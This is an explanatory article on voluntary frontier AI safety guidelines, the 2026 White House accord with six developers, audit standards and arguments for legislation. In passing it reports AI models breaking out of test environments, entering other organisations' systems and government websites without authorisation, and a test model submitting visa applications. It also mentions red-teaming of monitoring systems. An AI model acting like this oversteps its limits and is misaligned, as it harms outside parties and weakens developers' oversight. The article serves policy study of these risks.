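# Voluntary AI Safety Guidelines and Catastrophic Risk: What They Achieve, Why Developers Skip Them, and What Law Can Add

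## What voluntary AI safety guidelines ask developers to do

Voluntary AI safety guidelines are published recommendations for building, testing and releasing AI systems safely. Developers have no legal obligation to follow them. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and AI companies have written many of them since 2023. The most demanding ones address frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They aim to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society, rather than ordinary product faults such as a wrong answer or a leaked password.

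Definitions of catastrophic risk vary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets specific thresholds for the term, which Anthropic addresses in separate compliance documents. European regulators use a wider term, "systemic risk". The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains it as any risk of foreseeable, large-scale harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. A model that led to discrimination against millions of people could fall under the European term but not Anthropic's. Two companies can therefore both promise to manage the gravest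 risks and mean quite different events.

### Guidance, promises, company policies and law

People often use "AI safety guidelines" to mean any of four kinds of document, which differ in who wrote them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. It sorts the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where the risks lie), measure and manage. The actions under these headings "do not constitute a checklist", according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), so each organisation picks what fits. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the whole framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers similar ground but sets requirements for how an organisation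 manages its AI work. An auditor can check these requirements, and a company that meets them can obtain a certificate. Neither document names a level of dangerous ability at which a developer should stop.

A commitment is a developer's public promise to follow certain practices, which the developer can usually change on its own. Companies also make joint promises, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did at the White House in July 2023. Their eight commitments included having people attack their models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do. The companies said the promises would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. That autumn the British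 government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), urged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park.

The promises became more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it had chosen them. The strongest promise in the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the extreme, if a company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company's approach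 may "evolve in the future" if the company publicly explains the change. At the close of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve contain measures against misuse of a released model, arrangements for accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover model theft, and nine define thresholds for dangerous abilities. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine and for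 halting development in eight.

The fourth kind is binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and a South Korean framework law all impose some duties that developers cannot drop by changing their own published policies.

Developers are still making new voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with experts from more than 30 countries, records pledges by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 and public reports by at least 20 developers under a G7 scheme. Six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on frontier AI safety, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December. In early December, several of the same companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten broad principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse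 writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether these principles bind anyone.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

A developer can ignore the NIST framework without consequence. If it has signed the Seoul commitments, it risks no fine for breaking them, but journalists, rivals and its own staff can compare its conduct with the text. Customers and insurers can apply more pressure. A bank may refuse to buy from a supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an insurer may charge more or decline cover. A company that needs the contract will then treat the voluntary standard as a requirement.

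Legislators can go furthest, by referring to a guideline in a law. SB 53, as quoted by METR, obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, though each company still chooses much of what goes into it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it offers developers a way to show compliance with mandatory duties in the AI Act. Legislation now treats company safety policies "as a source and point of reference", according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

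### Following one model through the practices

Suppose a developer is training a model that it expects to be far better at biology than its last one. Most of the guidelines recommend roughly the same sequence of steps. Each step has a safety cost, which is the money, time and sales the developer gives up by taking it.

The work starts with threat modelling, which means mapping how the model could lead to great harm. For a biological weapon, the route might begin with a malicious person who has little training, continue with the model giving expert advice that this person would otherwise lack, and end with the making and release of a dangerous agent. The staff then look for the steps where the model's help would make the difference, to decide which abilities are worth testing. METR found that company frameworks also commonly cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automating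 AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Threat modelling takes the time of biologists and security experts but probably little else.

Testing is more expensive. The simplest tests are fixed sets of questions, which are cheap to repeat but show only what a model knows. A red team of specialists can probe further by adapting its questions to the model's answers. The most direct test is a trial with people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift". In a hypothetical trial where 10% of the unaided group and 25% of the aided group succeeded, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

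Such a trial can underestimate the risk from a model that refuses to discuss pathogens, because the model may still have the knowledge and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Careful developers therefore test a version with the refusals removed and give it good tools and instructions, which METR calls full capability elicitation. Seven of the twelve frameworks include it.

A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. METR, a nonprofit tester, could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring), according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). These sums are large for a nonprofit but small for an industry whose leading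 firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Cost is therefore unlikely to be what deters the largest developers from testing.

The developer next compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold, in the wording METR collected, also concerns novices and known threats.

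The thresholds look similar but use different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps relative to the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The choice matters because a company that compared each new model with its rivals' existing products could find very little added danger in each release while the total danger grew. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies do define acceptable risk in these marginal terms. They also found no established mechanism for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

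Test results seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, so they applied the stronger protection as a precaution. Comparing results with a threshold takes very little effort, but a bad result can delay a product.

If our imagined model has or may have crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that make misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model less likely. At this level Anthropic promises classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, continual red-teaming and payments to outsiders who find a way past the safeguards. The layers overlap on purpose, since any one of them will sometimes fail. For as long as the model is on sale, the developer has to pay for the computing power the classifiers use and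 for vetting trusted users. It will also lose some legitimate biologists as customers when their questions are blocked.

Most of those layers stop working if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief can then run the model without the developer's filters. For the threshold just described, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. For a model that could stand in for the world's few leading weapons specialists, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to protect against very capable attackers. The second recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it if other developers do not.

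Tight security slows research because engineers lose easy access to the models they are working on. Anthropic acknowledges that the goals in its public safety roadmap, which covers security among other areas, may require sacrifices from several teams, and that the work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The guidelines then ask developers to release the model in stages. A developer may open the model to a small group first, or offer it only through its own servers, so that it can add protection or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses that option if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Staged release causes delay, which can be open-ended. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day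 that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

Once people are using the model, the developer runs automated systems that look for signs of misuse, and staff close the accounts of those responsible. Some companies also monitor the AI agents they use internally. This monitoring needs testing too. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That is little work for such a result, though fixing the vulnerabilities and repeating the test will take more.

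Incident reporting means recording cases in which an AI system has caused harm and sharing them with others. Reporting exposes the developer mainly to embarrassment and lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, who can avoid the same mistake, so companies are likely to under-report. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI labs to report incidents of rogue behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

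Outside review can happen at several points in this sequence. An external assessor is a person or organization outside the developer that checks its models or safety practices, and an auditor is an assessor that checks them against a stated standard. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) considers outside checks a complement to internal work, most valuable when a model is near a capability threshold or the developer is trying a new kind of safeguard. Outside reviewers know the system less well than the developer's staff do, but they are independent and sometimes have rare expertise.

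Time is again scarce. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks and at most three. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, when it commissions a full outside review, asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. It has committed to such a review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that safety testing in general depends on companies voluntarily working with outside evaluators. A developer in a hurry can therefore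 give evaluators less time or leave them out.

Few people object to any of these steps. People disagree about how far to rely on them, and the answer depends on five questions. Does following the practices make a developer less likely to cause a catastrophe? Do developers keep their promises? How strong is the incentive to skip a step that takes a month when a rival is a month behind? What happened in other dangerous industries when companies wrote their own safety rules? What can law add to voluntary guidelines, and how might it weaken them?

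## The case for leaving safety practice to developers

The Trump administration wants AI developers to set and police their own safety practices, at least for now. Six companies accepted that arrangement when they signed the White House accord in September 2026, and a writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has welcomed it with reservations. The general case for this approach combines four claims. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, and they can change a guideline faster than a legislature can change a statute. A law passed too early may require the wrong practice. And good practice can spread between companies by example.

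### Knowledge, speed and premature rules

A developer holds the model's weights, the records of its training and the logs of how staff used it before release. Outsiders see these only if the developer lets them. Careful testing needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and for most leading models only the developer can supply one. The staff who trained the model also know which tools and instructions bring out its best performance, so they are less likely to underestimate its abilities. President Trump made a blunter version of this argument when he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

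This is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge the results alone, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Outsiders can also learn more than Trump suggests once a company gives them access, as METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring showed.

The argument from speed is that a company can rewrite its testing policy in weeks, whereas a statute needs drafting, hearings and votes. In December 2024, a House task force on AI published a report with principles and legislative proposals. Less than two years later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters at the White House that these had been "rendered obsolete". If Congress had enacted the proposals, developers would now be working under rules that the Speaker considers out of date.

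According to Duball, though, Johnson gave two reasons: the technology had advanced, and consensus had proved "elusive". Only the first supports voluntary guidelines, because a lack of consensus in Congress would hold back a law even if the technology had not changed. The flexibility that lets a company strengthen its policy in weeks also lets it weaken that policy just as fast, as Anthropic did with some of its promises in February 2026.

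If legislators had written a detailed testing law in 2023, when the main product was a chatbot, they might well have required developers to put a fixed set of dangerous questions to each model before release. By 2026, some of the most alarming incidents involved models that act on computers rather than answer questions. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents in which their models also got beyond the test environment. A law about chatbot answers would have missed these incidents, and the specialists who might have noticed the problem could have been busy complying with that law.

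That hypothetical law is poor because it prescribes a method. Legislators can require a developer to write a safety policy and follow it, as California's did in SB 53, and the developer can then change its methods without a new vote. So the worry about premature rules is a strong objection to laws that prescribe a method, but a much weaker one to laws like SB 53.

### How a race to the top would work

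The claim that good practice spreads by example needs explaining, because competition could just as easily push companies the other way. Anthropic gave the best-known account of how good practice might spread. Its 2023 framework tied each capability threshold to safeguards that the company promised to have in place before going further. Anthropic hoped these if-then promises would work in three ways.

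Safeguards compete with new features for the same engineers, and there is nearly always a reason to finish the feature first. Making a launch depend on the safeguards creates pressure inside the company to complete them, because the product team then wants them finished as much as the safety team does.

Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top, in which rivals would copy or outdo its policy. A published framework gives other companies a template for writing their own. Journalists, customers and job applicants can then ask why a rival has no such policy. If the first company adopts a safeguard and keeps selling its products, the others can no longer say that the safeguard is commercially impossible.

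A small example shows when leaving safety practice to developers would work. Two developers each earn 100. A safeguard costs 5 to run, and if only one developer has it, customers worth 8 will move to that developer from the other. A developer that adopts it alone earns 103, and its rival earns 92. The rival then does better by adopting it too, since both will earn 95. Each developer therefore earns more with the safeguard whatever the other does, even though both earn less than they did when neither had it.

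Now suppose that customers cannot tell which developer has the safeguard, so none of them switch. A developer that adopts it alone earns 95 while its rival still earns 100, so neither has a commercial reason to start. In this simplified market, a developer gains from adopting the safeguard only if the business it wins is worth more than the safeguard costs. (Staff who prefer to work for a careful company, or investors who prefer to fund one, could have the same effect as customers.) A race to the top therefore needs safety measures that outsiders can see and trust, which is one reason why it matters who audits them.

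Finally, Anthropic hoped that writing down thresholds in advance would help people agree about risks. If a model crossed one, other companies and governments could respond even if they had disagreed about how likely that was.

When Anthropic published the third version of its framework in February 2026, it said that having to meet its own standard had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, in particular its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. It thought such voluntary policies had helped shape early laws, including SB 53. Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had produced less agreement about risks than it had hoped.

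The claim about internal pressure is plausible, but it rests mainly on the company's own account. The copying is on public record, but its cause is harder to establish. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Governments used both summits to press for such policies. Anthropic's example probably helped, because it gave the summits' organisers and the other companies a model to work from. But the companies were also responding to governments, and nobody knows how many would have followed Anthropic without that pressure.

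Developers can also copy a document more easily than they can adopt the demanding parts of a practice, and a third of the frameworks in METR's comparison had no conditions for halting development.

### The White House accord

The White House accord is the most prominent recent attempt to make the voluntary approach work across the industry. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures, according to Mascellino.

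The document has two names. The news agency ANI, in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as does the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and Trump signed an order on the same day telling federal agencies to use it. The White House has since called the document simply "the Accord".

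Trump signed it with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had joined the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft made its own proposals two weeks later, when its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). No Chinese developer signed, though China's Zhipu.ai had joined the Seoul commitments.

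The signatories promise four layers of control. To illustrate them, suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers.

1. **Internal controls** should stop the model or at least raise an alarm. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
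2. **An internal review team** should find out whether the alarm worked and make sure that someone closes the gap.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** should carry out its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and see that the company fixes the problems they identify.

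Large companies already use a similar arrangement for their finances, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. The four layers don't set any level of dangerous ability at which a company must stop. In that respect the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. But it covers training as well as release, so it would apply to testing incidents like those Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

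The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to.

Trump describes the accord as "morally binding" and compares it to a constitution. He told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He relies on existing law enforcement to catch misuse, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. He also sees AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility"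 for safety.

The signatories talk more about trust. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Pichai said that the President had "asked us as an industry to step up". Huang saw no conflict between trust and innovation, and said that "safety is how trust is earned". This resembles the reasoning behind a race to the top, in which a safety measure recovers its cost because customers value it. Amodei, who has called for slower development, was more guarded, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

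In the Cato Institute's response, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Supporters of the voluntary approach could make the point about safety more often. If researchers are still inventing the best safeguards, a rule that slows experiments may also slow the development of those safeguards.

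### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton also runs the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

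The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening. The table is based on *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company is to do | Strength of the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
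| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

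These dates make the accord easier to check. By early January, an outsider should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and where its roadmap is, and a company with neither will find it hard to claim it kept its word. Getting from signatures to dates in just over two months is fairly quick for a voluntary agreement.

The order of the steps is less reassuring. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor could check its controls against, and those standards will be internal. The board committee is to meet by the day the standards are due, so it may have little to review beyond the company's plans. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table and still have no completed audit.

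### Penalties, publication and the auditors

Critics object that the accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place without learning whether the company passed. The accord also sets no standard for choosing auditors and, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, does not name any.

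Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The administration has issued one stern warning. In October the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late reporting, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). But its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account. The accord gives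 officials no formal way to put pressure on a company that ignores them, though they may have informal ones.

The most specific complaint is about auditors, and its best-developed version comes from within the auditing industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

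Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, then agrees to a narrow assessment of them and issues a favourable report. Customers could mistake the report for approval of the whole system. The situation is harder when an assessor finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the assessment's scope. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and state in their reports what they left out.

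Avani Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN has a similar interest, which he acknowledges in the title of his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms could gain customers from a rule that requires qualified auditors. They would gain more if the rule defined "qualified" as holding the kind of accreditation that established audit firms already have, which might shut out small research groups that know more about how models fail.

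Their interest is a reason to examine the remedy closely, but the gap is visible in the accord's wording. Desai does not claim that firms like hers can do everything. She thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. She points to a new product from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of the agents. She also warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers.

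The dispute matters especially for the voluntary approach. In the example of the two developers, the safeguard paid for itself only because customers could see which company had it. If a cheap, narrow audit earns the same public credit as a thorough one, customers cannot tell the companies apart, and the careful developer bears a cost that its rival avoids. Auditors would also be tempted to be less thorough, since a developer can choose the firm that asks the fewest questions. Supporters of self-regulation therefore have at least as much reason as critics to want a common standard for auditors.

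Supporters reply that the accord is meant as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and Amodei used the same phrase. Supporters argue that six rivals who disagree about the danger could agree on one page but would have argued for months over twenty pages, and that they can settle the details in the regular meetings they have promised to hold. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the text is vague, provided the companies do settle the details.

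The people who made the accord do not seem to agree about what should follow it. Its wording leaves room for legislation, but Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the signing as an achievement in itself, while Amodei stressed how much was left to do.

Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The organisation could decide who counts as an independent auditor and what an audit must cover, and it could expel members that refused to be audited. If the government also required developers to join, this would become co-regulation, in which industry writes the detailed rules and the state requires, approves or enforces them.

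## The case that guidelines need law behind them

Critics of the voluntary approach object that nobody can make a developer follow the guidelines, but they seldom dispute the recommended practices. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that without enforcement a standard is "only a suggestion". Soon after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, likewise called the companies' new promises "voluntary and unenforceable" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*.

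Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached this position from their experience on OpenAI's board. They were members when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and both left after he returned four days later. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that "even with every advantage", self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice" (quoted in Anderson, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). Their successors on the board dispute their account, and cite a law firm's review that found no safety concern requiring Altman's removal. Even if the successors are right, a board with formal power over the company could not keep Altman out once Microsoft and many of the staff objected. The White House accord also relies on a board committee.

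### The argument from unenforceability

The argument has five parts, which don't all have the same strength.

A developer that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose the developer is worth 1,000 and the catastrophe would do 100,000 of damage. A safeguard costs 50 and lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. On average it saves society 1,000, twenty times its cost. But the developer can't lose more than the 1,000 it is worth, so the safeguard saves it only 10 on average, less than the 50 it costs. On money alone, the developer should skip it. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, Brookings, 2024) describes the result as companies cutting corners and "forcing the rest of society to bear the costs". Liability for damages would not change this incentive, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them. This part of the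 argument therefore supports duties before release more strongly than lawsuits afterwards.

The developer also writes its own promise, decides what it means and can amend or withdraw it. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told a Senate subcommittee that there is no agreed method for deciding how much testing is enough. She said that in some companies the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in early 2025, according to Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He allows that the change may have been justified, but Google didn't need anyone else's agreement to make it.

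The least careful developer can decline to sign a voluntary code. Wheeler and Levin compare such a code to a chain that is only as good as its weakest link. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which cannot make anyone join. That example is weaker than it looks, because xAI signed the White House accord, while Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not. An American law could bind Microsoft and Amazon without their consent, but it would have far less power over a developer in China.

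Outsiders usually cannot see a breach. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier, which the company had not noticed at the time. If the developer can miss such an event, a customer is unlikely to notice it. Insurers also lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk, according to an August commentary in Fortune (2026). If they had one, they might charge careful developers lower premiums.

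Finally, a breach carries no set penalty. The Center for AI Safety wrote that companies could break their promises "without serious repercussions", but a reader of its newsletter objected that this was too simple. A company that drops a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees. If it used the promise to advertise a product or attract shareholders, it may be sued for misleading them. Wildeford adds that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a widely adopted voluntary practice can gain some legal force. These consequences are real, but they are uncertain and often slow, and most depend on somebody discovering the breach. A company could easily decide to risk them rather than accept a month's delay.

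### If every developer meant well

Toner told the senators that "even the companies that are trying hard to do the right thing" have a strong incentive to move fast, and she does not think bad character is the main problem. How much of the argument for law would still hold if every developer were trying hard to do the right thing?

A well-meaning developer would weigh harm to outsiders as if it were harm to itself, so its financial reason to skip the safeguard would be much weaker. But outsiders would still have no say in how much risk the developer imposed on them. Toner's testimony quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, at perhaps 10–25%. Someone who sincerely holds that view can still build the technology in the hope of making it safer, and so expose millions of people to a risk they would have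 refused.

Good intentions would do little to solve the problem of developers judging themselves. Honest people misread ambiguous test results, especially when a launch depends on the interpretation, and there would still be no agreement about how much testing is enough.

Secrecy would also still do damage, because an honest developer cannot easily prove its honesty. An equally honest rival may suspect it of cutting corners and feel pressure to do the same.

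Fewer developers would refuse to sign, though sincere developers can disagree about where the danger lies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta believes that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month", while Amodei wants an agency that can block releases. Penalties would matter least, although a chief executive might find a legal duty easier to defend to investors than a voluntary sacrifice.

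The strongest arguments for law are therefore that developers judge their own compliance and can withhold information, since both are problems even when everyone acts in good faith. These problems call for independent inspection and compulsory disclosure more than heavy fines. Critics who focus on the lack of penalties may be leading with a weaker argument.

### Incomplete, a first stage or an obstacle

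People who accept the argument disagree about what the guidelines themselves are good for.

Some consider voluntary guidelines useful but incomplete. The Center for AI Safety treats company policies as one layer of defence among several, though in 2024 it thought further campaigning for them was bringing diminishing returns. Toner wants Congress to supplement the guidelines by requiring disclosure of testing and incidents, establishing a federal authority to license auditors, protecting whistleblowers and clarifying liability. Wheeler and Levin would let industry keep drafting standards under government supervision. They point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which applies an industry-developed code to parts of the financial industry under the SEC's oversight, and to a similar body that aims to prevent blackouts on the North American electricity grid. CEPA, a think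 tank, suggests that the existing commitments and the Frontier Model Forum could grow into an enforcement body like the grid's.

This arrangement partly addresses the worry about premature rules. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, concedes that legislating during a technological change is risky, but he would have government oversee the standards and leave the methods to people who can revise them.

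Others see guidelines as a stage on the way to law. Companies try out a practice, the industry adopts it, and legislators make it compulsory once they know it works. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal regulators later built on them. SB 53 is good evidence for this view, since it turned publishing a safety framework from a voluntary custom into a legal duty for large developers in California.

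Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time for the whole sequence, whereas aviation had decades. Regulators have also tended to learn from disasters. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911, for example, killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. He points out that learning this way fails if the first disaster is large enough. So someone can believe that guidelines normally lead to law and still want legislators to act before the industry has settled on its best practice.

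The harshest critics argue that guidelines delay law by making it look unnecessary. Wheeler warned in July 2026 that the technical standards AI executives were offering could give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Görgen writes that the White House accord made self-regulation state policy.

Recent American policy is at least consistent with this. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and barred any reading of the order as permission for mandatory licensing. The order was a scaled-back version of a draft that the President had withdrawn. The accord followed three months later.

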